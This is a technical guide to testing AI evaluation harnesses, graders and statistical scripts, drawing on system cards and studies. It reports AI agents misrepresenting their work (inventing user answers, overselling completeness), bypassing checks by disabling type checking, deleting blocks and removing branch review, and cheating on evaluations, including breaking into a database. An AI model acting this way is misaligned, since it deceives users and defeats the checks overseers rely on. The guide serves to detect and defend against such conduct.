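Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 "extensively" through Claude Code to help debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure, according to section 1.2.4.4 of the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, February 2026).

Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure that measures it. It did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it thought models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and had found no evidence of such goals in this model. Anthropic also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It said it was developing mitigations but did not describe them in that section.

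thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects several critics' responses. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford called for independent evaluators with real authority and argued that transparency cannot replace oversight. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous but compared the process to a company marking its own homework. Ó hÉigeartaigh also saw a worrying direction of travel, and not only at Anthropic, but cautioned against simply punishing the most transparent company. Wildeford gave Anthropic credit for publishing so much detail.

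Mowshowitz objected that Claude models had done most of the evaluating, with little human supervision. Another of his arguments bears on Anthropic's second reason: as models become better at acting unnoticed, testers will keep seeing no attempts to deceive them, and at some point that may be because the deception works.

METR examined both reasons when it reviewed a companion report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It mostly agreed that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, although it found significant weaknesses in the argument. It also agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of such goals, but it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden them from the assessment, partly because models can often recognise an artificial test. METR still judged the risk of catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. The review was not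 fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

Neither of Anthropic's reasons covers ordinary mistakes. A model with no hidden goals can still write a wrong filter, and an engineer can accept it. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. METR then slightly raised its estimate of the chance that other experiments also had undetected problems. The review does not link these problems to code written by Opus 4.6, but the case shows that a published safety result can contain a measurement error.

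Anthropic has since tried using a different model as a reviewer. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, released in July, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions. Mythos 5 found the draft honest but identified two main shortfalls. The draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports suggested that it could pass on their claims without checking them. It also understated how often, according to internal measurements, Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft in response. Although Mythos 5 was not reviewing itself, it is another Anthropic model, and it checked the draft against staff discussions, which would not expose a bug that nobody had noticed.

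In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the confidence it expressed in February does not necessarily apply to newer models.

### How often agents oversell their work

A more everyday problem is that an agent may overstate how finished or well tested its work is. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), the AI research organisation Transluce measured how often this happens across 8,600 real sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from its own work.

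Transluce counted an agent as overselling if its messages would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work was materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the session's record supported. The agent did not have to intend this, but it had to have been able to give an accurate report. In one session, a planning tool was supposed to ask the user questions but returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each and saved them all as the user's decisions. When it presented a summary, the user asked where the answers had come from.

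The study also measured monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or bypasses a check on its work without permission. A case of either kind counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% of 4,788 | 5.7% of 3,627 |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
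| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% of 4,990 | 0.7% of 3,671 |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The study's headline figure of about 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to SWE-chat. The large gap between the two sets suggests that the rate depends heavily on the users, tasks and models. Opus 4.6 produced 3,741 of the SWE-chat sessions in the overselling analysis, and 34.5% of those contained overselling. Newer models may do better, but Transluce cautions against comparing models because each was used for different tasks.

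A judge model, Claude Opus 5, made these classifications. Claude Fable drafted the judge's instructions, and the researchers rewrote them after checking sample sessions and a small hand-labelled set. GPT-5.6 Sol then challenged each verdict of "severe". Transluce gives no error rate for the finished judge, and even a small one would matter because the behaviour is so rare. If the judge wrongly flagged as severe 1 in 100 of the sessions without severe overselling, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 1.8%. The judge also missed some overselling because it had trouble detecting lies of omission, such as an agent calling work ready to merge without having started a required review.

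The wider figure of 34.7% is the share of sessions flagged for at least one misleading claim, even if the claim concerned a side issue and the agent corrected it later, so it is not the probability that a particular statement is false. One user with unusually detailed review rules accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion.

Other evidence also indicates that the problem is common, but doesn't establish its rate. Vaughan found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of misalignment episodes, which is not the same as 22.58% of all sessions. Early users of Opus 5 told Anthropic about overconfident claims, some based on fabricated data, although the company's own tests showed a substantial improvement in how often the model disclosed bad or lazy work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that such behaviour may be more common on hard tasks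 whose results are difficult to check, and writing evaluation code is often such a task.

### Permissions instead of instructions

Telling an agent not to touch the tests is not enough. In the sessions that Transluce studied, agents bypassed checks despite explicit rules in their instruction files. One switched off type checking, which catches certain programming errors, by adding a line to the files in two directories. Another deleted the trigger for an automatic block that was in its way. A third removed the review requirement from a project's main branch, merged its own code, and then restored the requirement.

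The protection therefore has to come from permissions that the agent cannot change. In the document example, the specification, the tests and the reference answers belong in a separate store, and the author model's account must not be able to write to it or change its settings. The model can read most of the tests, but the team should hold back some of them, say four of the thirteen, so that code written to fit the visible tests does not pass them all.

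The official test run should happen outside the author model's session. Each time the code changes, a server should fetch it, add a fresh copy of the protected tests, run them and save the complete output. The output should include how many tests ran and how many were skipped, because some faulty graders count a skipped test as a pass.

Sometimes the author model correctly reports that a test is wrong. It can then propose a change, which a person approves and records in a log with the reason. Transluce's instructions to its judge offer a useful criterion: a legitimate repair preserves the test's ability to distinguish right from wrong. Adding a missing unit to a test's input meets this criterion, but changing the expected grade for "413" from 1 to 0 because the grader rejects it does not. The author model must not be able to edit the log either, since agents in several sessions wrote entries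 that only an independent agent was supposed to write.

The subject model also needs limits. In the example it receives and returns text, so the main precaution is for the harness to send it the question without the reference answer, which is stored in the same task file. A subject model with tools can search files or the network, so it should work in an environment that contains neither the grader nor the answers, and the grader should run elsewhere after the subject model has stopped. These precautions are warranted because models sometimes cheat. METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks, and Transluce mentions an internal OpenAI agent that broke into a production database at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

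### What "all tests pass" is worth

When the author model finishes the grader and reports that all tests pass, the report may be true, or the model may have run only some of the tests, run them before its last change, or not run them at all. Transluce's rates depend too much on the setting to give the odds that any one report is false, but they are high enough that a team shouldn't publish a score based on such a report.

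A good report is easy to check. In one session from the study, the agent reported that 256 tests had passed and that it had left out 8, and the test program's output matched. A team can ask for the exact command and these counts every time, then compare them with the server's log. If the log shows that all thirteen tests ran and passed on the current version of the code, the agent's statement adds nothing. Without such a log, the statement is only a reason to run the tests. Passing also proves little about answers unlike the thirteen test cases, none of which contains "€412.5m".

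## Testing the harness and the grader

To add "€412.5m" to the tests, somebody has to decide what grade it should get. An author model that can run the grader can simply submit the answer, see a 0, and write a test that expects 0. The test passes, but it only records what the code already does. A person would start from rule 5 of the specification, which lets words from the unit follow the number but doesn't mention currency signs or abbreviations. Read strictly, the rule also gives a 0, but the person may well find that too harsh and amend it, before the first official run, to allow a unit's usual symbols, such as "€", "m" and "%". The expected grade is then 1, and the test fails until somebody repairs the grader.

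A test is reliable only if its expected answer is correct, and a model that has seen the code tends to derive that answer from the code.

### Tests that protect a fault

A *fault-enforcing test* passes on faulty code and fails once the fault is fixed. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) counted such tests in three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas). They took 145 accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) and planted 60,780 small faults in and around the changed functions, such as replacing a plus with a minus or altering a constant. They kept only the 17,538 faults that the project's own tests missed but a model-written test detected within eight attempts.

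Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the code from before the change, the faulty code from after it, and the difference between the two, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed. The researchers ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct code, which gave four possible outcomes.

| Class of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
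|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced the fault were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call should raise an error.

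The rule for accepting tests explains part of the gap. Tools of this kind keep a test only if it passes on the code being tested, so on faulty code they can keep only weak and fault-enforcing tests. The few fault-revealing tests in the table were still failing when the six turns ran out, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them. A coding agent that edits its tests until they all pass follows the same rule.

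Fault-enforcing tests also persist as the code changes. Charoosaei and colleagues carried 2,480 pairs of a fault and its fault-enforcing test forward through as many as 49 later pull requests. Between 83% and 91% of the tests, depending on the project, still enforced their fault at the end. Almost all the others no longer did because someone had rewritten the faulty lines. The generated tests exposed only seven faults, after later changes made the faulty code crash. The projects' own tests eventually failed on the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit and 8% of the pandas cases.

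These percentages apply to code that already contains a fault, and the procedure selects for faults that the existing tests miss. Correct code can't have fault-enforcing tests. The faults are also artificial, the simulated developer accepts every test without reading it, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model. Results varied so much between pull requests that the 95% interval for SciPy's 16.9% runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. Still, fault-enforcing tests clearly outnumbered fault-revealing ones in all three projects.

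The work grew out of an earlier study by some of the same group, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024), which asked four models to write or judge expected answers for code from 24 Java projects. The models mostly captured what the program did, whether or not its developers had intended it. They did better when tests and variables had meaningful names, presumably because the names indicate some of what the developers intended.

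If the code misleads the model, one remedy is to hide it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this helps in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks, then asked the models for tests. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written in a conversation that already contained the faulty code detected about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests did not close the gap. Nor did showing it the description along with the code, which was only 1.9 points better than showing it the code alone. Test coverage doesn't explain the difference, since both sets of tests ran between 95% and 99% of the lines. The researchers had picked faults that were hard to detect, and most of the models were small, so the difference between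 the detection rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

Hiding the code helps only if a good description replaces it. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) tested two older models by giving them tests with the expected answers removed and no description of the task. Adding the whole faulty class raised the share of correct expected answers from 41% to 54%, but much of that gain came from more tests compiling. Among the tests that compiled, the correct share fell from roughly 83% to 70%, although the comparison is loose because different tests compiled in each condition.

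For an evaluation, the team should work out the tests' expected answers from the specification, before the code is written if possible. If a model helps, it should work in a new session that contains the specification but not the code. When a test fails, the team should first check whether the code is wrong. The model that wrote the code shouldn't be able to get a pass by editing the test, which is why the previous section put the tests where that model can't write to them.

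### Unit tests for the grader

A unit test checks one small piece of code on one input. The specification came with twelve hand-worked cases for the grader, and the table adds eleven. The author model may suggest inputs like these, but a person works out each expected result from the rules.

| Output of the subject model | Reference answer and tolerance | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
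| "Answer: €412.5m" | 412.5 ± 0.5 | Correct | Rule 5, as amended |
| "Answer: 1,250" | 1250 ± 5 | Correct | Rule 5 allows commas between thousands |
| "Answer: 1250" | 1250 ± 5 | Correct | The comma is optional |
| "Answer: 12.5%" | 12.5 ± 0.1 | Correct | Rule 5, as amended |
| "Answer: 0.125" | 12.5 ± 0.1 | Incorrect | The question asks for a percentage |
| "Answer: 12.62%" | 12.5 ± 0.1 | Incorrect | Rule 6: no rounding before the comparison |
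| "Answer: 412.5 or 398" | 412.5 ± 0.5 | Unreadable | Rule 5 allows one number |
| "I can't discuss company finances." | 0 ± 0 | Unreadable | A refusal without "Answer: none" |
| An empty reply from a completed run | 0 ± 0 | Unreadable | No answer line |
| "Answer: 412.5", after exactly 10 minutes | 412.5 ± 0.5 | Correct | Rule 3: the limit itself is allowed |
| "Answer: 412.5", but the run goes on past 10 minutes | 412.5 ± 0.5 | Crashed | Rule 3 |

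The expected result includes a group, such as "unreadable" or "crashed", as well as a grade of 0 or 1. Six of the eleven answers earn a 0 but belong to three different groups, so a grader could put one in the wrong group and still give it the right grade. That mistake would then appear in the counts that rule 7 requires. For the last two rows, the test should use a simulated clock to avoid a ten-minute wait.

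Some of these rows settle questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether to accept "412.5 or 398" because it contains the right number. If the grader accepts it, a subject model could raise its score by listing every figure on the page. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes resistance to this trick in its checklist for graders that search a reply for the right answer.

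Here is a plausible first draft of the function that reads the answer:

```python
def extract(reply):
    match = re.search(r"Answer:\s*(-?\d+\.?\d*)", reply)
    return Decimal(match.group(1)) if match else None
```

The pattern accepts an optional minus sign, some digits, and then perhaps a decimal point and more digits. A comma ends the match, so the function reads "Answer: 1,250" as 1. This test exposes the fault:

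```python
def test_thousands_comma():
    assert extract("Answer: 1,250") == Decimal("1250")
```

A model that ran the function first and copied its output would end the same test with `Decimal("1")`. That version is fault-enforcing. It passes now but will fail once somebody fixes the function to handle commas, and that failure may lead them to undo the fix.

One of the original twelve cases also exposes the comma fault, but only by luck. The function reads "412,500" as 412, which is exactly 0.5 below the reference answer, so the grader accepts an answer it should reject. If the tolerance had been 0.4, the grader would have rejected it for the wrong reason and the test would have passed. The extracted number is therefore worth testing as well as the final grade.

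The draft has two more faults. It uses the first answer line, although rule 5 requires the last, and it ignores a second number on the line. The tests include a case for each fault.

### Rules that must hold for every input

Unit tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. In *property-based testing*, the tester instead states a rule that must hold for all inputs of some kind, and a program generates hundreds of inputs in search of one that breaks it. In Python, the usual tool is a library called Hypothesis:

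```python
@given(st.integers(-10**6, 10**6))
def test_commas(n):
    assert extract(f"Answer: {n:,}") == n
```

The second half of the last line writes each whole number with commas and checks that the extractor returns the same number. The draft extractor passes for every number from −999 to 999 and fails for all others. Hypothesis then searches for the simplest failing number to report, probably 1,000.

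Several rules for the document example follow directly from the specification:

- Changing the order of the tasks does not change the score.
- If an answer is correct, any answer closer to the reference answer is correct too.
- Text before the last answer line does not change the grade.
- Turning a wrong answer into a crashed run does not change the score.

The first rule finds leftovers from earlier tasks, such as a previous number that a grader reuses when it cannot find a new one. Leftovers can also help the subject model. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by reading the git history (a record of file changes) from earlier trials. The last rule catches the script that reported 68.4%. If one wrong answer became a crash, the script's 390/570 would become 390/569, and the score would rise to 68.5%.

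Models are fairly good at proposing such rules. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 read Python packages, infer rules from the documentation and code, test them, and report any bugs. It went through 933 modules from 100 popular packages and wrote 984 bug reports, at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the package's maintainers. A scoring scheme helped to find the best reports. Of the 21 with top marks, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

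One real bug the agent found was in NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution occasionally returned a negative number, though the distribution has no negative values. The agent used this property to write a test that exposed the bug, and NumPy has since accepted a fix. A wrong random number doesn't cause a crash, so this bug is similar to the silent errors that matter in an evaluation.

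The 56% is probably higher than the rate for the full set of reports, because the 50 came from the best-scoring 80%. The reviewers' first verdicts also agreed only weakly (κ = 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so even experts found it hard to tell a bug from intended behaviour. The agent had the same difficulty when it reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. A team with a written specification has an easier task, because it can check a proposed rule against the text.

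The agent's tests needed checking too. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, an account of the same project for Anthropic, describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed every error. The agent noticed this on a second look, removed the wrapping, and found a bug.

Random inputs can also fail to expose faults. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast numerical code, checked programs on random inputs that were not varied enough, and according to Zhu and colleagues this inflated the share of programs judged correct by 31 percentage points. In their example, a function returns 0 for every negative number, so a program that always returns 0 passes if all the inputs are negative. In the document example, a generator that never produced a number above 999 would miss the comma fault. A grader that rejects everything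 satisfies all four rules in the list, so ordinary unit tests are still necessary.

### Planting faults to test the tests

A grader may pass all its tests because it is correct or because the tests are weak. *Mutation testing* helps to distinguish these cases. The tester plants a small fault in a copy of the grader, then runs the tests to see whether any fail. The share of planted faults that the tests catch is the mutation score.

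Each of the ten faults in the table was added to a separate copy of a correct grader. The first twelve tests are the hand-worked cases from the specification.

| Planted fault | First twelve tests | A test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| "Less than" replaces "at most" | Catch it | "413" |
| Ordinary arithmetic replaces decimal arithmetic | Catch it | "0.8" against 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| The first answer line counts, not the last | Catch it | "398", later "412.5" |
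| The grader ignores minus signs | Catch it | "-412.5" |
| A comma ends the number | Catch it | "412,500" |
| An unreadable reply becomes 0 | Catch it | "I found no such figure." |
| The tolerance is always 0.5 | Miss it | "12.62%" |
| A percent sign divides the number by 100 | Miss it | "12.5%" |
| The grader ignores a second number | Miss it | "412.5 or 398" |
| The grader marks what a crashed run had written | Miss it | "412.5" in a run that goes on past 10 minutes |

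The first twelve tests catch six of the ten faults, a mutation score of 0.6. Adding the eleven new tests raises the score to 1.0. The most instructive miss is the fixed tolerance. Ten of the twelve cases have a tolerance of 0.5, and the other two get the same grade at 0.5 as at their own tolerance, so a grader that used 0.5 for every case without reading the task file would have passed.

A perfect score on ten faults means only that the tests catch those ten. The person who writes the tests should not also choose all the faults, since someone who overlooks percentages when writing the tests will probably overlook them when choosing the faults. A second model is well suited to adding faults and can produce a hundred faulty copies in minutes. Some copies will behave exactly like the original, for instance if the fault swaps the two numbers inside an absolute difference. No test can catch those,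 so they don't belong in the count.

Coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, is a common but poor substitute for mutation testing, because a test can run a line without checking what the line does. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, therefore reports a mutation score, the share of planted faults that its tests catch. Although a second author had audited the tests, they still missed 684 of about 4,000 faults, spread over 154 of the 185 tasks.

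A quicker check comes from Yin and colleagues' audit of their own test cases, which had to expose three useless graders: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. In the document example, a grader that rejects everything would pass seven of the first twelve tests, and someone skimming the log might think it was nearly finished.

Another way to test a grader is to leave it unchanged and plant faults in the answers. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports 35,873 such trials on graders for scientific computing tasks. After calibration, the graders accepted all 7,065 valid answers and rejected all 28,808 faulty ones. Some faults were subtle, such as those made by rerunning the reference solution with one wrong input value, which gives a well-formed answer to a slightly different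 problem. For numerical answers, the graders accepted every error up to 0.99 times the tolerance and rejected every error of 1.01 times or more. These results don't cover an error exactly equal to the tolerance, which a subject model can produce by rounding 412.5 to 413 when the tolerance is 0.5. A team with round tolerances should therefore test that case too.

### Whole runs with a known score

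Unit tests don't check how the parts of a harness work together. A harness can pair a reply with the wrong question, or drop a document, even when each function works correctly. To test the whole system, the team replaces the subject model with a short program whose correct score is known in advance.

| Program in place of the subject model | Score it should get |
|---|---|
| Gives the reference answer to every question | 100% |
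| Gives the same answers in other permitted forms | 100% |
| Returns an empty reply | 0% |
| Always writes "Answer: 0" | The share of questions for which 0 is correct |
| Gives near-misses | 0% |
| Gives 390 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, and crashes 30 times | 65.0% |

The first program should find each answer from the document and question it receives. If it used only the question's number, it would score 100% even if the harness sent every question with the wrong report. The second program detects a grader that accepts only the exact text in the task file. The last one would have caught the 68.4% before anyone paid for a call to the subject model.

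A near-miss that is meant to be wrong can turn out to be correct. Moving each reference answer by slightly more than the tolerance, such as 1.01 times the tolerance, is an easy way to make near-misses, but it leaves the answer unchanged when the tolerance is 0. Changing the sign also has no effect when the answer is 0. Somebody should therefore check every near-miss that the grader accepts before concluding that the grader is at fault.

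Makers of agent benchmarks have begun to require such runs. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for writing Terminal-Bench tasks, requires that the tests fail when there is no solution and pass with the reference solution. Harbor, a framework for running such tasks, has a built-in "Oracle" agent for checking the reference solution, but it works only if the task includes one. After Fetanat repaired the faulty scorer described earlier, the scorer passed every reference solution and failed every deliberately wrong one. It also now gives credit only if a success message appears after the tests, so tests that never run can no longer produce a pass.

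The empty run takes the least work of all these tests, and several benchmarks have failed it. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returned nothing on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. It scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Many of those tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed. The grader checks that the database is correct at the end, which for these tasks means unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, they found that an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a smaller case in WildClawBench, where an agent read a book chapter, stopped without writing the requested summary, and received full marks.

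An empty run can score above 0% even when the code is correct. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 5 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks accept a run in which nothing happens, because the right outcome requires no change to the database and no particular reply. The grader works as designed on these tasks, but it cannot distinguish an agent that correctly refuses from one that is broken, so the empty run's score should appear next to the real scores. The paper also shows how to make near-misses for complex tasks without calling a model, by corrupting one database entry in the record of a successful run. τ-bench's grader correctly lowered the score from 1 to 0 when it graded the corrupted record.

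Known-score runs miss faults that none of the programs trigger. Yin and colleagues found 35 tasks in Terminal-Bench that counted skipped tests as passes. Such a task can still meet both of the guide's requirements if an empty submission makes its tests fail rather than skip. Terminal-Bench's *harbor index* mentions a task in CRUST-Bench, another programming benchmark, that an agent can pass by writing the expected value into its program, because the grader never checks whether the computation ran. An empty submission fails that task and the reference solution passes it, so only a near-miss designed to use that shortcut would reveal the problem.

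### CORE-Bench, from 78% to 95%

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after changes to the agent harness and the grading. Anthropic's guide does not separate the two causes, but *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the benchmark's maintainers in December 2025, does. Switching the harness to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%. Manual corrections to the grading added the other 17 points. The maintainers marked eight failed tasks as correct after reading the answers, and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

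One of the faults was in how the grader set the range of accepted answers. The maintainers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one more run. For three runs, this is usually the mean plus or minus 4.97 times the standard deviation. The interval is wide enough when results vary, but some tasks give exactly the same result every time, so their standard deviation is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point. An agent that reported 96.12 for 96.124991… therefore failed. Submitting each reference answer rounded to two decimals as a test would have exposed this immediately.

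Neither Anthropic nor the maintainers suggest that a model wrote the faulty grader, and the maintainers describe the intervals as their own design. Zhu and colleagues don't attribute the τ-bench and SWE-Lancer faults to a model either. These cases show what such checks can find, but not how often models make these mistakes. The graders that Yin and colleagues collected from 19 models are better evidence of that.

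The maintainers describe a correction that regraded only tasks Opus 4.5 had failed, so it could only raise the score. If the grader had also accepted some wrong answers, the corrected score of 95% would be too high. The new score is also hard to compare with older ones for models whose failures nobody had reread.

The faults had gone unnoticed partly because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. Anthropic now treats a task as probably broken if no frontier model solves it in many attempts. A grader that passed its tests with last year's subject model is worth rechecking when a much stronger model arrives. It makes sense to start with the questions the new model still gets wrong, then check a random sample of all the graded answers to estimate the remaining error.

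## Testing statistical scripts on data with known answers

Nobody can tell whether an analysis script's interval is right just by looking at it, whereas a person can compare "Answer: 413" with the reference answer and decide what grade it deserves. Counting 390 correct answers out of 600 is easy, but the "plus or minus 3.8 points" is harder to check because it describes how much the score would vary with other documents, and the real data contain only one set. The subject model's true accuracy is also unknown, so a test on the real data has no expected answer.

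The usual solution is to simulate data with a chosen true accuracy and check whether the script recovers it. Because the script reads only a file of results, these tests don't require running the subject model, and a thousand of them take very little compute.

### Inventing the data

The first dataset should be small enough to solve on paper. The specification already has one for the score, with one correct answer, one wrong answer and one crash. For the interval, four documents with five questions each are enough. If the subject model gets every question right on two documents and every question wrong on the other two, its score is 50%. The five answers on each document agree, so the 20 answers carry no more information than four. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the truth, is therefore √(0.5 × 0.5/4), or 25 points. A script that prints 11.2 points has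 ignored the documents and divided by 20. Some scripts will print 28.9 points because they apply a common correction for small numbers of groups. The specification should say whether to use this correction, although with 120 documents it changes the standard error by less than 1%.

The next step is to test the script on simulated data. The tester picks a true value, such as an accuracy of 65%, and a program draws random results based on it. One simulated dataset is not enough, because a correct script will sometimes print 62% or 68% by chance. Over 1,000 datasets, the average score should be very close to 65%, and about 950 of the 95% confidence intervals should contain 65%. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called the *coverage*.

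```
truth = 0.65
contained = 0
repeat 1,000 times:
    for each of 120 documents:
        flip a fair coin
        heads: draw one result and use it for all 5 questions
        tails: draw a separate result for each question
        (every draw is "correct" with probability 0.65)
    save the 600 rows in the format of the real results file
    low, high = interval from the analysis script
    if low <= truth <= high: add 1 to contained
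print contained / 1,000
```

The coin gives answers on the same document a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means they are no more alike than answers on different documents and 1 means they always agree.

A script that compares two models should also be tested on data with no effect. The tester simulates many datasets in which both models have the same true accuracy and counts how often the script reports a significant difference. At the usual 5% level, that should happen in about 5% of the datasets.

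Real results can serve as no-effect data too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Another way is to randomly swap the model names on two models' real results, document by document, many times. This averages out any true difference but preserves the correlation within documents, so nobody has to guess the size of that correlation. In *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026), Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich similarly shuffled the participants' treatment labels in two published experiments.

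Coverage tests can also reveal that a formula is inaccurate even when the script applies it correctly. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several interval methods on 80,000 simulated datasets per experiment. With 100 independent questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It does worst when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets every question right, for example, the interval has zero width. For independent questions, Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval, which common Python libraries include, or a simple Bayesian interval.

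### Five questions on one document

Simulation is most useful for catching the mistake in the 3.8-point margin, which treats correlated answers as independent. The *design effect* is the factor by which correlation within groups raises the variance of a score. For groups of equal size it is 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per document and ρ is the correlation between answers on the same document. With five questions per document and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 600 questions give only as much precision as 200 independent ones.

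The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. For a score of 65%, it rises from 1.95 to 3.37 points, and the 95% margin of error rises from 3.8 to 6.6 points. The interval is therefore 58.4% to 71.6% instead of 61.2% to 68.8%.

If the analysis script used the textbook formula, the simulation above would print about 0.74. The interval extends 3.8 points on either side of the score, which is only 1.13 times the score's true standard error, and a score falls that close to the truth about 74% of the time. With 1,000 repetitions, the standard error of a measured coverage near 95% is about 0.7 points, so the simulation should print between 0.936 and 0.964 in most runs if the script is correct. A hundred repetitions would be enough to distinguish 74% from 95%, but not 92.5% from 95%.

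The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and real values vary a lot. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that estimates the effect from the results themselves:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (textbook) + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ is the score on one question and *s̄* is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions on the same document. A pair adds to the sum if both scores are above average or both are below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. In the dataset with four documents, each document has 20 such pairs, each worth 0.25. The sum over all four documents is 20, and dividing it by 20² gives 0.05. Adding the textbook part, 0.0125, gives 0.0625, whose square root is 0.25, the same 25 points as before.

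Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three public tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the textbook one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. With that correlation, the margin in the document example would be 5.6 points.

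Accounting for groups of related tasks sometimes makes no difference. The 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, share 11 game scenes, yet the average correlation within a scene was zero and the design effect was 1.00. Grouping did affect the certainty of the main result in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), which compares data-analysis agents. The smaller agent beat a larger model by 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the interval excluded zero when the analysis treated the 80 tasks as independent. But the tasks came from shared templates, and resampling whole template families gave an interval from −0.125 to +0.562. The difference was 0.237 in both analyses, so a reader who saw only that number could not have known that the interval had changed.

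### Other faults that simulation exposes

| Fault in the script | Data to invent | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores shared documents | Answers that correlate within documents | Coverage well below 95% |
| Ignores that two models answered the same questions | Two equal models that find the same questions hard | Far fewer than 5% false alarms |
| Treats repeated runs as new questions | Several runs per question, with easy and hard questions | Coverage falls as the number of runs grows |
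| Drops missing values | 5% of runs crash and count as failures | The average score is too high |
| Makes many comparisons without a correction | A dozen equal models | At least one "significant" pair in most datasets |

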